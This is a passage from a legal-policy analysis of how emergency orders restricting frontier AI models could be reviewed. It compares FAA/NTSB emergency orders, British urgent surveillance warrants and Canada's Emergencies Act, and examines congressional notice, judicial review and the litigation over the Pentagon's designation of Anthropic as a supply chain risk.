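Pilots' groups and airlines wanted the NTSB to go further. The Transport Workers Union proposed that the FAA have to show it would probably win the case, as a party seeking an emergency injunction must in court. The National Business Aviation Association wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known the facts before it declared an emergency. The FAA replied that five days is too short to find facts and that the 60-day appeal exists for that purpose. This is a fair answer if the holder can survive 60 days without the certificate, as an employed pilot with savings might, but a small charter company might not last that long.

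The second review does test the facts. The FAA revoked the air carrier Air Trek's certificate by emergency order, and in 2009 the NTSB found the agency's case unsupported. The board later ordered the FAA to pay some of the company's legal costs. So a high success rate for the FAA in the first review is weak evidence that its allegations are true.

Emergency orders can also give the FAA advantages unrelated to danger. AOPA, a pilots' association, explains in its December 2024 article *The FAA is Declaring Emergencies to Get Priority Handling from the NTSB* that the FAA generally cannot bring a case over events more than six months old unless it alleges that the pilot is unqualified. It typically makes that allegation in an emergency order. The reviewer's tight deadline then leaves the pilot little time to prepare a defence, while the FAA has usually had months to build its file.

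The NTSB's independence is weaker than it was in 2000. President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on agency heads makes such dismissals much harder to contest.

### Urgent surveillance warrants in Britain

In Britain, a minister can authorise a warrant to intercept someone's calls and messages. Ministers and some police chiefs can also authorise warrants for "equipment interference", which mostly means hacking phones and computers. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must normally approve either kind of warrant before it takes effect. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms and can remove one only if both houses of Parliament agree, or on narrow grounds such as imprisonment. They work in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose page *The double lock* explains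 the two-stage approval.

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, an urgent warrant takes effect before a judicial commissioner has approved it. Whoever issued it must inform a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to approve or refuse it. A warrant issued on a Friday needs a decision by the end of Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can also order the agency to destroy what it collected. An approved urgent warrant lasts five working days unless the agency renews it, which also requires a commissioner's approval.

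The commissioner checks whether the warrant was necessary and proportionate, using the principles courts apply when reviewing government decisions. This review is broader than the first review by the NTSB's judges, because a commissioner need not assume that the agency's facts are right.

IPCO reported for 2017 that officials had used the urgent route when, for example, someone's life was at risk within 24 hours or a large drug shipment was about to change hands. The 2024 figures come from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

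| Warrants in 2024 | Interception | Equipment interference |
|---|---|---|
| Considered by a commissioner | 3,059 | 3,036 |
| Approved | 3,058 | 3,028 |
| Urgent | 264 | 565 |
| Refused | 1 | 8 |

The report does not separate urgent refusals from the rest. If all nine refusals concerned urgent warrants, the commissioners refused about 1% of urgent warrants, but the true figure may well be zero. When IPCO published the previous year's report, it took low refusal numbers as a sign of careful applications and rigorous review (*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, 2025).

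Some evidence supports that view. In 2024, commissioners asked applicants for more information in 93 cases across all the powers they review, and most of those applications passed after an explanation or a revision. A separate IPCO team decides requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom. It made about 320,500 decisions that year and rejected only 65 requests, or 0.02%, but it sent back 29,129, or about 9%, for more work.

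The commissioners are also willing to reject warrants that a senior minister has approved. In 2018 one of them rejected two warrants for large sets of personal data that the Foreign Secretary had approved for the intelligence service MI6. According to IPCO, the commissioner was not persuaded that the head of MI6 had considered the application properly.

Outside reviewers' main weakness is that they usually depend on the agency for the facts. The target of a secret warrant does not know about it and so cannot correct a mistake. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (July 2026) describes a serious failure of this kind in a case about an MI5 informant known as Agent X. MI5 falsely told two courts, and IPCO twice, that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. One of its officers had departed from the policy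 when talking to a BBC journalist, and MI5's own file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted someone to check.

IPCO also needs access to documents and money. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let it see certain documents, the first refusal of its kind, and IPCO did not get them until September 2024. In October 2024 it went from 15 commissioners each working 90 days a year to 13 each working 80, a 23% cut in judge-days. IPCO says this has not reduced the service for approving warrants. That may be true of speed, but the published figures don't measure how closely the judges read each application.

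### Canada's Emergencies Act

The Canadian system relies more on compulsory reports. Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which had given the cabinet very wide powers. The cabinet can declare a public order emergency only if it has reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to Canada's security, as defined in the law on the country's intelligence service. The situation must also be one that the provinces can't handle and that no other Canadian law can deal with.

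A declaration takes effect at once and expires after 30 days unless the cabinet continues it. Several reviews then follow:

- Within seven sitting days, the government must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration. It ends if either house refuses.
- The government must give Parliament the emergency orders themselves within two sitting days. Secret ones go to a committee of members from both houses, which can cancel or amend them.
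- The same committee reviews how the government uses its powers and reports to Parliament.
- Within 60 days of the emergency's end, the government must set up an inquiry, whose report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end.

The government first used the Act on February 14, 2022, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). Hundreds of vehicles had occupied central Ottawa since late January in a protest against pandemic rules, and other protesters had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures banned some assemblies, restricted travel and required banks to freeze the assets of people involved. Banks froze roughly 280 accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. The government ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate had voted.

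| Reviewer | When | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | February 2022 | Confirmed the declaration |
| Public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau | February 2023 | The government met the legal threshold |
| Federal Court, Justice Richard Mosley | January 2024 | Unreasonable and unlawful |
| Federal Court of Appeal, unanimous | January 2026 | Unreasonable and unlawful |

The parliamentary committee began work in March 2022, after the emergency was over, and was still working on its full report two years later. Rouleau finished on time, after hearing more than 70 witnesses, including Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The government gave him some cabinet papers that it would normally have kept secret, but it did not release the legal advice the cabinet had relied on.

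Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the cabinet had been entitled to act. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and acknowledged that reasonable, informed people could disagree. Mosley reached the opposite conclusion but found the question almost as close, writing that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been at the table with them.

Rouleau and the courts differed partly over the meaning of the law. The intelligence service had told the government that the protests did not meet its own definition of a threat to Canada's security, which required serious violence for a political purpose. Rouleau thought the cabinet could take a wider view, using police information and the risk that the protests would turn violent. The courts held ministers more strictly to the definition, and did not count economic damage from closed borders as violence, however large it was. Police had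 found weapons at the blockade in Coutts, Alberta, but they had dealt with it under ordinary criminal law.

The courts and Rouleau also disagreed over whether ordinary law was enough. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing into the United States, the day before the declaration, and the courts took this as evidence that existing powers worked. Rouleau gave more weight to the failure of policing in Ottawa and to the fear that new blockades would appear as quickly as police removed the old ones.

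Rouleau also had a different job from the courts. He was writing a history of the crisis with advice for next time, and his report could not cancel the declaration or compensate anyone. He could accept a reasonable judgement by ministers under pressure, but the courts had to decide whether the government had shown that each legal condition was met. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026), the government asked the appeal judges for great deference because the cabinet stands at the top of the executive. The judges answered that this argument confused the final choice to use the Act with the legal conditions for using it.

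The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) also found that the measures had violated protesters' freedom of expression. The court called the account-freezing order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion" and found that it had authorised unreasonable searches. Courts have more often deferred to governments over emergencies, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), so the ruling is unusual.

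It also came very late. The emergency lasted nine days, the first judgment took 23 months and the appeal took another two years. The judgments may restrain the next cabinet, but the banks had unfrozen people's accounts long before any reviewer reported.

The same disagreement would probably arise with AI. Two competent reviewers could accept the same test results for a model and still differ over whether a risk is "present or impending", or over how much violence or damage an official must be able to foresee. If each reviewer had to address the facts and the legal test separately, readers could at least see where they disagree. Canada's three reports mix the two, so it takes some work to discover that Rouleau and Mosley were fairly close on what happened.

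### Why few reversals prove little

The number of orders a reviewer overturns is easy to count but also easy to misread. Suppose an agency issues 100 orders, and the reviewer mistakenly overturns 1% of the sound ones. In the first case below, the agency is careful and the reviewer is good at spotting bad orders. In the second, the agency is careless and the reviewer misses most of its mistakes.

| | Careful agency, good reviewer | Careless agency, poor reviewer |
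|---|---|---|
| Bad orders out of 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of catching a bad order | 80% | 10% |
| Bad orders overturned | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sound orders overturned by mistake | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| **Total overturned** | **1.79** | **1.9** |
| Bad orders left in force | 0.2 | 9 |

These are averages, so the actual number in any hundred would usually be between zero and four. The two totals are almost the same, yet the second system leaves 45 times as many bad orders in force. Even a statistician who knew these were the only two possibilities would need about 90,000 orders to tell them apart reliably from the total alone.

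In general, if an agency issues *N* orders, a share *b* of them are bad, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the rest, then

reversals = *N* × [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

An outsider knows *N* and the number of reversals but has to guess the other three quantities. IPCO's nine refusals out of 6,095 could mean that the applications were excellent, or that many were poor and the commissioners had no means of recognising them. For the NTSB's first review, the rules give part of the answer, because the judge must assume that the FAA's allegations are true and therefore has zero chance of catching a false one.

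A high rate of overturned orders would also be hard to interpret, because the agency could be reckless or the reviewer could be overturning sound orders. A reviewer may prevent bad orders that are never counted, because officials who expect strict review do not submit weak cases.

Blind re-review would distinguish the two cases in the table. A second panel would receive a sample of the orders that the first reviewer upheld, mixed with some that it overturned, without knowing which were which. If the panel objected to 80% of bad orders and 1% of sound ones, it would object to about one upheld order in the first case and about eight in the second. A sample of 50 would often be enough to show the difference.

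The second panel needs better evidence than the first had, or it will repeat the same mistakes. Anyone who reread MI5's written assurances about Agent X would have believed them again. The panel should be able to read the agency's files, question the staff who gathered the evidence, and repeat any disputed test. This takes more work than rereading the paperwork, so it makes sense to do it only for a sample of cases.

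An oversight body could also plant fictional cases among the real ones, some with a serious flaw, and count how many of the flawed cases its reviewers catch. This count would measure *d* directly, and the reviewers' decisions on the sound fictional cases would measure *f*. Airport security services test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display. Planting cases is harder when a reviewer can telephone the official who signed the order, so someone in the agency would have to cooperate with the test.

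Evidence that is easier to collect would help too. IPCO could publish refusals of urgent warrants separately, along with the reasons and the number of warrants that agencies withdrew or rewrote after being questioned about them. If cases go to reviewers at random, large differences between reviewers' refusal rates would suggest that the outcome depends on who reads the file. Some emergencies can also be checked afterwards, for example by finding out whether a shipment arrived within 24 hours, as an agency had predicted.

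### A reviewer for AI orders

The American system is the closest model for Section 8 because an outside body reviews an order against a named party, which can respond. But its timetable would not fit without changes. If a provisional order were served on March 1, 2027, the developer could petition by March 3 and have a ruling on the emergency by about March 8. The second review could last until the end of April, but the order would have lapsed by April 15. The five-day ruling might be the only outside decision made while the order was in force, so requiring the reviewer to accept the government's facts as true would leave very little to review.

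A reviewer with five days cannot repeat months of testing either. MMO Legal Services, a firm that commented on the NTSB's rules, suggested a useful compromise. The FAA would swear that it believed there was an imminent danger, and the judge would presume the FAA's facts were true unless the pilot could rebut them. For an AI order, the official who ran the tests could swear to the results and attach the raw output. A developer would then win in the first week if it showed that the testers had used the wrong version of its model.

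The table's arithmetic is even less useful when orders are rare. Suppose the government issued ten AI orders over several years. With either agency in the table, there would be about an 83% chance that the reviewer overturned none of them. Ten orders are too few to sample, but it would be feasible to re-examine every one, including those the first reviewer had upheld. Canada completed a public inquiry into a national crisis in under a year. An inquiry into one model and one order should take a few months, and a fixed deadline in the statute would make it harder for a government to delay the inquiry.

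Secret technical evidence is a harder problem. British commissioners can read classified files, and a panel of technical experts advises them, so judges who are not engineers can still review a complicated hacking warrant. A reviewer of AI orders could have the same access and advice, and could also hear the developer argue against the order, which is not possible with British surveillance warrants. The developer knows its model better than anyone in government. If the evidence were too secret to show the company, a lawyer with a security clearance could argue its side and put technical questions to its engineers without revealing the source. Using cleared lawyers would not have prevented the Agent X failure, where MI5 misled them as well as the courts. The reviewer should therefore be able to question the testers directly and inspect their logs, and officials who give false answers should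 face penalties.

Few people could review emergency orders over AI systems, and those who could might wait a year for the first one. By then their knowledge of the models would be out of date. The NTSB's judges, by contrast, hear aviation cases all year, and British commissioners see thousands of warrants. Regular practice on fictional orders would keep a small roster of judges and engineers ready. It would also show, before a real order arrives, how many flawed orders they catch.

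The reviewer would also have to decide whether the order stays in force during the review. If it does, the developer and its customers could lose the use of the model for five days. Suspending the order too early could let someone use the model for an attack, and a developer that published the weights could never get them back. The NTSB's judges can only leave an order in force or suspend all of it. A reviewer of AI orders should also be able to suspend part of one, for example by letting existing business customers use the model on the developer's servers, where access can be shut off within minutes, while the ban on releasing the weights continues. Partial access would be a poor choice if the alleged danger were help with a pathogen, because a user would need to get the instructions only once.

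The law should also say what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. An urgent British warrant expires after five working days unless a commissioner approves its renewal, so it lapses if nobody decides. That is tolerable when a lapse usually means losing one investigation. An AI order should instead stay in force for, say, two more days while a second reviewer decides.

A compulsory report could also cover cases where the government should have acted but did not, since these leave no order to review. The report would have to list every warning of an imminent catastrophic risk that private assessors sent to the Secretary and state what the Secretary did about each.

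## Notice to Congress and review by courts

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send every emergency order to Congress, and it would let developers challenge some of those orders in court. The section has no equivalent of Canada's compulsory inquiry.

### What Congress would receive

Under subsection (i) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must send a copy of each order, within three days of issuing or renewing it, to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committee of each house. The Secretary must include the written finding (or, for a provisional order, its preliminary basis), any technical assessment, and any written reasons for skipping notice. When an order ends, or when the Secretary or a court narrows or suspends it, the Secretary must tell the committees within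 seven days and explain why. At least every six months, the Secretary must also report on all the orders, hearings and lawsuits of the period and on any changes to the department's published test methods.

Congress would learn much more than the public. If a provisional order lasted 18 days, the committees would receive it by day 3, but the Secretary would never have to publish it. The bill allows redactions only in the published versions, so the committees should get the full text, with any secrets in a classified annex.

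Section 8 does not forbid a committee from publishing the unclassified part. The Constitution also protects legislators from legal action over what they say and do in their official work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest in its record. The next year the Supreme Court held that this protection covered what he and his aides did at the hearing. A legislator who thought the Secretary was hiding a weak provisional order could probably make the order public.

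The list of four committees includes no intelligence committee, although the most sensitive evidence behind an order might come from the National Security Agency. The Secretary also does not have to tell Congress about each refusal to withdraw an order, so the committees might not know that a developer had repaired its model and twice applied for withdrawal without success.

### Why notice may change nothing

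A committee that dislikes an order can summon the Secretary to a hearing, subpoena documents, ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, or draft an amendment to the law. These steps take time, and the committee's majority usually decides whether they happen. If the majority belongs to the President's party, it may not want to embarrass a member of the cabinet. Members of the minority can write letters, but the five senators who wrote in August 2026 seem to have received no public reply.

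No committee can cancel an order. Congress could do so only by passing a law, which the President could veto. Congress has a faster procedure for overturning agency rules, but it doesn't cover rules that apply to one particular company. Even a unanimous Congress would find it hard to act within the 45 days of a provisional order.

Experience with military action suggests that notice to Congress can achieve little by itself. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and presidents have filed well over a hundred reports. In 2019 both houses voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, and in 2020 they voted to bar hostilities against Iran. President Trump vetoed both resolutions, and the Senate failed to override either veto.

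A notice can still be useful. An official who knows that four committees will read an order within three days may take more care over it, and the committees will have the original reasons on file if the official later gives different ones. But Section 8 could go further and require the Secretary to testify within 15 days of a provisional order, in closed session if necessary, and to answer written questions from the senior minority member of each committee. An old law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies without the majority's consent. But neither committee would receive the notices, and the courts have not settled whether members can sue an agency that refuses a request.

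### Suing over an order

Subsection (k) requires lawsuits over emergency orders to be filed only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and move as quickly as possible. The loser has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which must also move quickly. Using one court stops a developer from looking for a friendly judge elsewhere and prevents contradictory rulings in different states.

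Filing a lawsuit does not pause the order. The judge can set aside or limit a final order only if the Secretary broke the law, abused the discretion it gives, or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which is the usual test for federal agency decisions. The judge checks whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave an explanation that fits it, but does not have to agree with the result. If the department's testers got working attack code in 7 of 20 attempts and the developer's testers got none in 200, the Secretary would probably win after explaining why the developer's tests were too weak, but would probably lose after ignoring their results.

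In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. A Secretary could therefore expect deference on how often a model produces attack code, but much less on whether a disaster three years away is "impending".

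The bill is unclear about whether a judge can pause an order before deciding the case. Judges can normally pause a government action early if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Section 8, however, allows the judge to "suspend, or stay" a final order only after determining that it is unlawful, which, read literally, requires a ruling on the whole case first. Another sentence provides that a lawsuit does not pause the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which suggests that the drafters expected some early pauses. A judge could reconcile the two provisions by making a preliminary determination that the order is unlawful, but the government would surely object.

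A developer that wants to challenge a final order must comply with it and bring its own lawsuit. It cannot defy the order and then argue in an enforcement case that the order was invalid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), because sellers had been able to challenge the controls in a special court. Developers would have no such opportunity while an order was still provisional.

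### Orders that never reach a judge

Under the bill, no court can review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final order, except on certain constitutional claims. The developer can then challenge both orders together. If the provisional order instead lapses or the Secretary withdraws it, the bill does not provide for ordinary review.

If the Secretary suspended a model on March 1, rejected the developer's arguments at a hearing on April 2, and let the order lapse a week later, the model would have been offline for 39 days and no judge could ever rule on whether the evidence was adequate. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would also have escaped ordinary review. A Secretary with weak evidence would be safest letting the order lapse, and could use the weeks before then to press the developer for concessions.

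The constitutional exception is narrow. It covers a claim that Section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue that Congress had no right to create the power, but it is less clear whether the developer could argue that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for criticising the government. That claim might survive under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which held that courts do not read a law as barring constitutional claims unless Congress makes that intention clear. But a company should not have to litigate whether it can bring the claim while its main product is offline.

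There are sensible reasons to delay judicial review. A provisional order rests on a preliminary judgement, so a judge would be reviewing an unfinished argument. Government testers would spend the first week of an emergency preparing sworn statements. A judge who paused a sound order could also do permanent harm if the developer then released the model's weights. Due process often permits the government to act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank official could wait up to 90 days for a decision. However, a grand jury had already indicted that official, which gave the Court some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. A provisional order under Section 8, by contrast, would not need approval from anyone outside the government.

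An order would harm the developer from the first day, and the developer's only hearing would be before the official who issued it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land on which they had begun to build a house, and it argued that they could not sue until it tried to enforce the order. All nine justices disagreed, partly because the couple faced growing penalties while they waited. Congress can override that ruling by statute, as Section 8 would, but a developer facing penalties of $10 million a day would have a much stronger version of the couple's complaint.

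An expired order can still be worth reviewing. The Securities and Exchange Commission once suspended trading in a Canadian company's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court heard the case even though the orders had expired, because such short orders would otherwise escape review. It ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers.

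Congress could follow that example without letting a judge interrupt the response to an emergency. It could give a developer 60 days after a provisional order ended to ask the court to declare the order unlawful. The ruling could not restore lost sales, but it would show the next Secretary what counts as enough evidence. The case for early review is strongest for questions that a judge could answer in a day or two from the order itself, such as whether it describes one of the dangers listed in the bill.

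### Restricting a model for another reason

Subsection (l) makes Section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model when the reason is "in whole or in substantial part" an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited both trade policy and a looming catastrophe would still have to use Section 8. Otherwise the restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the Washington district court. No other law could authorize the restriction unless it expressly referred to Section 8.

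The rule depends on the official's reason, so an official could avoid it by stating a different one. In a private export-control letter, for example, the official could cite the chance that a foreign military's intelligence service might use the model. The developer would reply that the real fear was a cyberattack on the power grid that could kill hundreds of people, but it would need evidence. Judges usually accept an agency's stated reason and look only at the documents the agency considered. The challengers in the 2019 census case had more success because they had unusually revealing emails.

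An official could also avoid Section 8 by claiming a smaller danger. If a model might help someone injure 30 people, or cause a disaster that is not yet impending, the exclusivity rule does not apply. The official could then use any other law that fits, perhaps one whose restrictions do not expire. It would be odd if the government could restrict a model for longer by alleging a lesser risk.

Export control is the most tempting alternative because courts have so little power to review it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the main judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the "arbitrary or capricious" test. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution or that the Commerce Department plainly exceeded its legal powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company,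 made that argument after the department restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the restriction in 2022 because the company had not shown that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit on its authority.

A Secretary who uses an export-control letter instead of a final order under Section 8 avoids the expiry date, the published finding and most of the court review. The bill would improve on current law in one respect, because a developer that received such a letter could sue on the ground that the department was really acting on a catastrophic risk, and the court would have to consider that question despite the exemption in export law.

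Congress could make the rule harder to evade by basing it on an order's effect as well as its stated reason. If a federal restriction on safety or security grounds made a frontier model unavailable to the US general public for more than a few days, Section 8's time limits and court review could apply regardless of which law the official had cited. Restrictions that affected only foreign buyers would remain ordinary export controls. Companies might respond to a narrow restriction by shutting off everybody to make it a broad one, so the court would have to check whether the developer could reasonably have kept serving Americans.

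### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

No court has reviewed an order under a law like Section 8. The closest large case concerns the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded its Claude models from military systems. Unlike an emergency order under Section 8, the exclusion did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. But it took effect immediately, without the usual notice, and the department defended it on national security grounds.

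The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

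The formal designations followed on March 3 under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Required before acting | Consultation, a written determination that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress | The same kind of written determination, and notice to the supplier with a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
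| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Anthropic sued | March 9 | March 9 |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the designation | April 8: the judges refused to pause the designation |
| Judgment | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Days from lawsuit to judgment | 171 | 200 |

Anthropic argued in both cases that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, had given it no chance to respond, and was misusing laws meant for saboteurs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also disputed that the matter was urgent enough to justify skipping notice. The Pentagon had told the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The company did not receive the written determination under Section 4713 until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

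The Pentagon replied that it could not rely on a supplier that built its own limits into a military tool and might add others. It said the cause was that Anthropic had refused a contract term, not the company's opinions. Thayer, who filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon, made a similar point about the California judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that national security must not end judicial review, but thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for commanders.

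In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and failed to meet the conditions of Section 3252. The government also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and she rejected a separate claim about the President's constitutional powers. She also refused the government's request to delay the judgment briefly, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

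The judges in Washington were more cautious from the start. In April they accepted that the designation would probably cost Anthropic money it could never recover, but they thought this mattered less than leaving the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They postponed deciding whether the designation was lawful. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon meanwhile reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it on June 3, three months after making it.

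The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation in September. The majority read "manipulate" to include openly training a model to refuse certain tasks, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

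On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

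### What the judges could check

Both laws required a written determination, so the Pentagon had to give the courts the documents behind its decision. Lin called the record slim. Its main explanation was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Because Michael had made a specific technical claim, the company could show that it was wrong.

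Lin could also compare the memo with what officials did. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to write that. The government later pointed to a leaked memo in which the chief executive criticised the Pentagon. Lin noted that the press reported it only after Hegseth made his determination, so it could not have been one of his reasons. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that at a July hearing, after the government had filed more emails, she said the record had "gotten worse for the government".

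Neither the documents nor Hegseth's letters to Congress described any less intrusive measure that the Pentagon had considered, such as restricting Claude to certain systems. The committees had received the notices the law required, but the omission had legal consequences only because Anthropic sued. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to consider milder restrictions, so a developer could not win on the same ground, though Congress could add that duty with a one-sentence amendment.

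The two courts considered some of the same issues and gave them very different weight.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had refused some government requests | One agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Built-in restrictions had stopped government work more than once |
| Anthropic's question about the use of Claude in a military operation | The company did nothing to stop that use and told the Pentagon it had no objection | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed |
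| No notice before the decision | A violation, since the company could have corrected a basic misunderstanding | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Anthropic's public statements | The real reason for the punishment | Not the reason, which was the refusal of a contract term |

Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she first checked whether its conduct matched the fear it described. The majority in Washington asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably have had that fear, a much easier test to pass. The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement, because the constitutional claims were very similar. Lin's approach seems better suited to a case about motive, since an official can always describe a reasonable fear afterwards.

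The D.C. Circuit may defer less on a Section 8 order than it did in the September ruling. Two weeks before that ruling, the same court rejected the Energy Department's broad reading of "emergency" in the Campbell power plant case. Judges tend to give the government more freedom when it chooses its own military suppliers than when it controls what a private company does with its property. A Section 8 order is closer to the power plant case because it restricts what a developer can offer to anyone.

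Developers have more reason to worry about how courts treat procedural mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to the rehearing petition, the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless because hearing Anthropic first would not have changed the decision. Under Section 8, a court could examine a Secretary's reasons for skipping notice only after a final order, when the developer would already have had a chance to respond. The government could then nearly always argue that skipping notice had made no difference. The duty to give notice would have more force if the court had to rule on the omission separately, even when it upheld the final order.

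The lawsuits also show why temporary relief matters. Suppose the Secretary issued a final order on April 15, 2027, and the developer sued that day. If the case moved as fast as the California one, the judgment would come on October 3, 81 days after the original order had expired. The preliminary ruling in California took only 17 days, so a similar ruling here would come by May 2. Section 8's requirement of speed might bring the judgment sooner, but a careful ruling on disputed technical evidence could still take months. Congress should therefore state explicitly that a judge may pause all or part of a final order if the developer is likely to win, after weighing the harm that could follow if the model turned out to be dangerous.
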